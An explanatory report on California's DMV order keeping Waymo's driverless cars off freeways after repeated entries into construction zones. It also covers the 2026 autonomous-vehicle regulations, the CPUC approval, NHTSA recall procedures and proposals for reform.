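The DMV changed two of Waymo's permits, one for deployment (the public ride service) and one for testing without a driver, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore can't run driverless cars on freeways, even for testing, but it can still offer driverless rides on surface streets. Testing with a specialist at the wheel needs a separate permit, which the DMV apparently left unchanged, since Potter reported that this testing was continuing.

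In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the department acted because it had found "an imminent hazard to public safety" in the "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones". He cited the three cars at Burlingame and the car that tried to pass the traffic break on Interstate 280. He said both incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the Bay Area incursions of 18 May. He probably meant Waymo's own pause and the June remedy, because nobody has reported a DMV order from the spring.

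The order has no end date. Waymo must first provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will then review the evidence, and the cars will stay off the freeways if it still finds deficiencies or if new information points to a continuing hazard. By the end of November the DMV had set no timetable.

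These conditions go further than the November federal recall, which concerns closed freeway lanes and doesn't clearly cover a traffic break. California also asks about emergency vehicles, so Waymo could complete the recall and still have to show that its cars will stay behind patrol cars weaving across a freeway. The phrase about other situations is open-ended, so the DMV can ask about problems that turn up later, but Waymo has no fixed target for its tests.

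### How a restriction differs from a suspension

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV's only formal sanctions were suspending or revoking a company's permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a June legislative hearing. The DMV ordinarily had to give 30 days' written notice before doing either, under the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*. It gained the power to restrict a company's operations on 28 April 2026, when it adopted new regulations for driverless vehicles.

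The new regulations let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, hours, speed or area, keep its cars off certain types of road or out of bad weather, or require a person in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift the limits by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem.

The state had needed something like this in 2023 for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. That August, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV didn't want to shut the service down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. On 2 October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permission to drive without a human after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained that permission,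 and General Motors eventually stopped funding the service.

By June 2026, according to the California State Assembly, the DMV had taken action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, since it first allowed driverless cars. The DMV restricted Waymo six days after the Burlingame incursions. A partial restriction is easier to justify quickly because it does less harm if the regulator is wrong. Suspending the deployment permit would also have removed Waymo's driverless cars from city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest.

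The DMV can also revoke a permit over an "imminent hazard", according to Inside Global Tech, a legal publication, but it chose a narrower measure. Software that misreads a row of cones on a freeway may also misread one on a city street. The danger there is much smaller, because a car at 25 mph needs only about a sixth of the distance to stop that it needs at freeway speed, but the order doesn't require Waymo to show how its cars perform at city street closures.

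### What California can measure

To get a deployment permit, a company must certify that its cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk" of a crash or injury, a term the regulations don't define. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the 2026 rules also require a company to prepare a structured safety case and drive 50,000 test miles at each stage before moving to the next, first with a safety driver and then without one.

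The 50,000-mile requirement is too low to reveal much about rare failures. If a company drove all those miles on freeways and its cars passed a closure every 50 miles, they would pass 1,000 closures. By the rule of three, passing them all without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 333. Waymo had already driven far more than 50,000 miles, logging 61.5 million in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The safety case is more useful because the DMV can ask which closures Waymo tested and why it thinks they were enough.

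The rules also changed what companies have to report routinely. Every permit holder must now report crashes, total mileage, system failures and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car gets stuck and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Companies with testing permits must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more.

Slade's ride in May would probably have appeared in these reports only as mileage, because his car hit nothing, didn't get stuck and left by an exit. Even a car that stopped inside the cones and needed a driver to retrieve it might not count as an immobilization, because the definition covers stops in an "active travel lane", and a closed lane arguably isn't one. Hard braking counts only above 5 m/s², so a test car that detected the closure late and braked at 4 m/s² would also go unreported.

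The DMV also dropped its disengagement reports, in which companies testing cars had to explain why the automated system had been switched off. The replacement reports cover cases where a test driver takes over because of a system failure, which the rules describe as a malfunction. Software that runs normally but misclassifies a closed lane as open may not count. Waymo's specialists could therefore take over near cones many times this winter without the company having to report it routinely. The DMV can still request records of those takeovers as part of its review, and it should, because they are the most direct evidence available of how the new software handles real closures.

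A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as a clear danger to others. The DMV can then request video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. The officers on Interstate 280 were well placed to issue such a notice, though nobody has reported whether they did. Many closures have a road crew but no police officer, and the crew can't issue a notice.

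The state has also given local emergency officials a way to warn a whole fleet. They can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter, and the company must direct any cars already inside to leave within two minutes. That could help after a serious crash or during a fire, but it would be slow for a traffic break, since a car at 65 mph covers just over two miles in two minutes. As the California DMV describes it, the system is for emergencies, so a contractor closing a lane for repaving could not use it.

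### What the Public Utilities Commission decides

Waymo also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether a company may charge passengers for driverless rides. The commission reviews the company's passenger safety plan, which must explain, among other things, how riders can get help and what happens if someone threatens them. The DMV decides whether the cars can drive safely on public roads.

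On 14 August 2026, two months after the June recall, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved an updated version of Waymo's plan. Waymo needed the approval to extend its paid service to more of Northern and Southern California and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The DMV had approved both changes the previous November. Before deciding, the commission's staff asked Waymo for more information about unaccompanied children and about passengers' safety when service breaks down.

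The approval was not based on an assessment of how the cars drive on freeways, so it is not evidence that the June remedy worked. Commission staff referred objections about road safety back to the DMV. After a ride like Slade's, the commission can ask how a frightened passenger reaches someone at Waymo, but the DMV has to ask why the car drove through the cones.

### The federal recall process

US law doesn't require NHTSA to approve driving software before a company puts it on the road. The table shows who took each step in the June recall (26E035).

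| Step | Who took it | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to recall | Waymo's Safety Board | 8 June |
| Report the defect | Waymo | 12 June |
| Acknowledge the recall | NHTSA | 17 June |
| Install the remedy | Waymo | 16 to 29 June |
| Resume freeway driving | Waymo | 25 June |
| Describe the finished remedy | Waymo | 2 July |
| Investigate whether it worked | NHTSA, if it chooses | Nothing announced by the end of November |

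Waymo filed its full description of the remedy a week after its cars returned to freeways. In its first report, the company had promised an update only "once a remedy is deployed". NHTSA may have asked Waymo questions privately, but in its published letter the agency didn't set a test for the cars to pass or tell Waymo to wait for the agency's agreement before resuming freeway driving.

The amended report describes what Waymo changed but doesn't mention testing. It also gives no failure rate for the old or new software, so readers can't tell how much less often the new software missed closures.

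NHTSA checks that a company has described its remedy, as it did when it demanded an amended flood report. This check ensures that the form is complete, but a company can fully describe a remedy that it wrongly believes will work.

The follow-up reports are unlikely to help regulators much. In its June letter, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it owed eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly track how many recalled vehicles have received the remedy. That is useful for an ordinary recall, in which many owners never take their cars to a dealer. Waymo had updated every driverless car by 29 June, so it could report full completion even though its cars began entering closed lanes again in October.

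Waymo's recall also lacked the check that owners provide in an ordinary recall. If a carmaker repairs the brakes on 100,000 cars and the repair doesn't work, some owners will notice and complain to NHTSA, whose letter gives a hotline for complaints. Waymo owns every car in its recall, so the only outsiders likely to notice a failure are passengers, police and road crews, and they can't tell which software version a car is running.

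NHTSA opened its recall query about school buses in November, but by the end of that month it had not announced one about the freeway remedy. Claims Journal's 23 November list of federal investigations of Waymo mentioned the one on school buses and another into a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January. NHTSA opened the school-bus query almost a year after Waymo finished installing the school-bus remedy. At the same pace, it would open a query about the freeway remedy in June 2027.

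The second freeway recall may have made a query seem less urgent, because Waymo has accepted that its cars still enter closed lanes. But that recall doesn't require Waymo to explain publicly why the first remedy fell short. In a query, NHTSA could ask for the test results from June and the software version each car was running in the autumn. This information would help explain the later incursions.

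The two systems differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. California's order keeps the cars off the freeways until Waymo persuades the DMV that they are safe, whereas under the federal recall they could return as soon as Waymo was satisfied, and NHTSA would have had to find a problem afterwards.

### Arizona, Texas and Florida

California's order applies only in that state, and nobody has reported a similar one from Arizona, Texas or Florida. Waymo voluntarily paused freeway driving in Phoenix, Austin and Miami. It said the pause was temporary, to "evaluate our performance", and has published no conditions for ending it.

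Waymo could therefore send driverless cars back onto freeways in Phoenix while California is still reviewing the same software. This would not be surprising, since Waymo brought public freeway rides back to Phoenix first in July. The California DMV would then get evidence from real roads, but gathering it would put Arizona's road crews at risk.

Waymo has reasons to be careful in those states even without an order. A serious crash in Arizona would damage its case in California, and the company says it is also working with officials in other states. Even so, it kept driving there after Burlingame until California acted.

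### Proposals for change

The strongest opposition to the 2026 rules comes from unions. The Teamsters (2026), who represent truck drivers, have sued the DMV over the part that allows driverless heavy trucks. They argue that the department's process was so flawed that a court should repeal the regulations. Peter Finn, who co-chairs Teamsters California, cites Waymo's failures as a warning about driverless trucks, which can be up to 16 times heavier.

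The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but its argument about weight is sound. At the same speed, a vehicle 16 times as heavy carries 16 times the kinetic energy, and cones offer even less protection against it. The DMV requires 500,000 test miles at each stage for trucks, compared with 50,000 for lighter vehicles. It adopted the truck rules in the same package as its new enforcement powers. If a court struck down the whole package, the state could lose the power it just used to keep Waymo off freeways.

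Safety advocates disagree about how much to demand of the companies. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several cycling groups supported Waymo's expansion before the Public Utilities Commission. Supporters argued that driverless cars could reduce crashes and drunk driving. Koopman accepts that the cars could improve safety overall but wants companies to justify their safety claims to an independent assessor. These positions are compatible, since a regulator could let the cars keep driving in cities, where their record is good, and require an outside assessment before they return to freeways.

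Public safety officials in San Francisco complained for years that driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews. The state legislature responded in 2024 with AB 1777, the law behind the police notices and emergency zones. It also requires that a remote human operator be able to immobilise a car, which could help when a car enters a closed lane, if staff learn of it in time. Officers holding back traffic need cars to stay behind them without anyone having to make a phone call. The new rules give a company 30 seconds to answer a first responder's call, and a car at 65 mph covers more than half a mile in that time.

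San Diego's transit agency, the Metropolitan Transit System, told the California Public Utilities Commission that stalled driverless cars could block its buses and trolleys, and that cities and counties should help decide whether the service comes to them. Waymo replied that the commission had already rejected a local veto because it would create a patchwork of rules. Waymo has the better argument on freeways, because a car going from San Francisco to San José on Highway 101 passes through more than a dozen cities and can't follow a different freeway policy in each. Local officials have a stronger claim to be heard about their own streets.

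The industry also wants Congress to modernise federal law. Waymo executives have testified there about "outdated" robotaxi regulation, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. The June recall supports part of that complaint, since its forms include questions about dealers and owners, and Waymo has neither. But regulators could reasonably require more evidence under a process designed for driverless fleets than they do now.

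Road workers have the most at stake, yet news reports on California's order mostly quote the DMV and Waymo. A rule written for workers might begin by requiring companies to report each time one of their cars enters a closed area, even if it hits nothing, and how many closures their cars passed. Companies already have to report mileage to the DMV, so this would extend an existing duty. The state could also see a rising failure rate before a crash or a passenger's video revealed it.

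NHTSA could require test results before a company puts cars back into the conditions that led to a recall. The main objection is that if companies had to wait for federal approval of every update, their cars might keep driving with a known defect that could have been corrected within days. That objection is much weaker when the cars are already off the freeways. Waymo could install the new software at once and use it on city streets while NHTSA checked the evidence for freeway driving. Riders would have slower trips for a few more weeks, but road crews wouldn't have to rely on the company's judgement alone.
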